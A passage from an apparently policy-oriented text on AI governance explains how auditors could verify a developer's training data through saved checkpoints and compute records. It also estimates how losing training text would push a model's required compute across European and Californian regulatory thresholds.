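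The auditor would also need to know that the developer had trained on the dataset it handed over. In one method under study, proof of training data, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them. The auditor repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of training and checks that each one leads from one saved copy to the next. Records of computing power make cheating harder, because a developer that secretly trained on extra data would have to account for the chip hours it used. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would list both the dataset and the chips for each training run.

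Limits on data and compute can also reinforce each other. Under the scaling law used earlier, a Qwen2.5 model that lost 90 per cent of its training text would need to be about 440 times as large to perform as well. Because it would train on a tenth of the tokens, its training compute would rise about 44 times, from 7.8 × 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^26 operations. That would take it from below the European threshold to above the Californian one. A developer short of text would therefore need far more chips, which a government can control more easily than text.

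This effect requires a very large loss of text. If the developer lost half its text, it could double the model's size and still use the same training compute, so opt-outs at their present level would not push any developer over a threshold.
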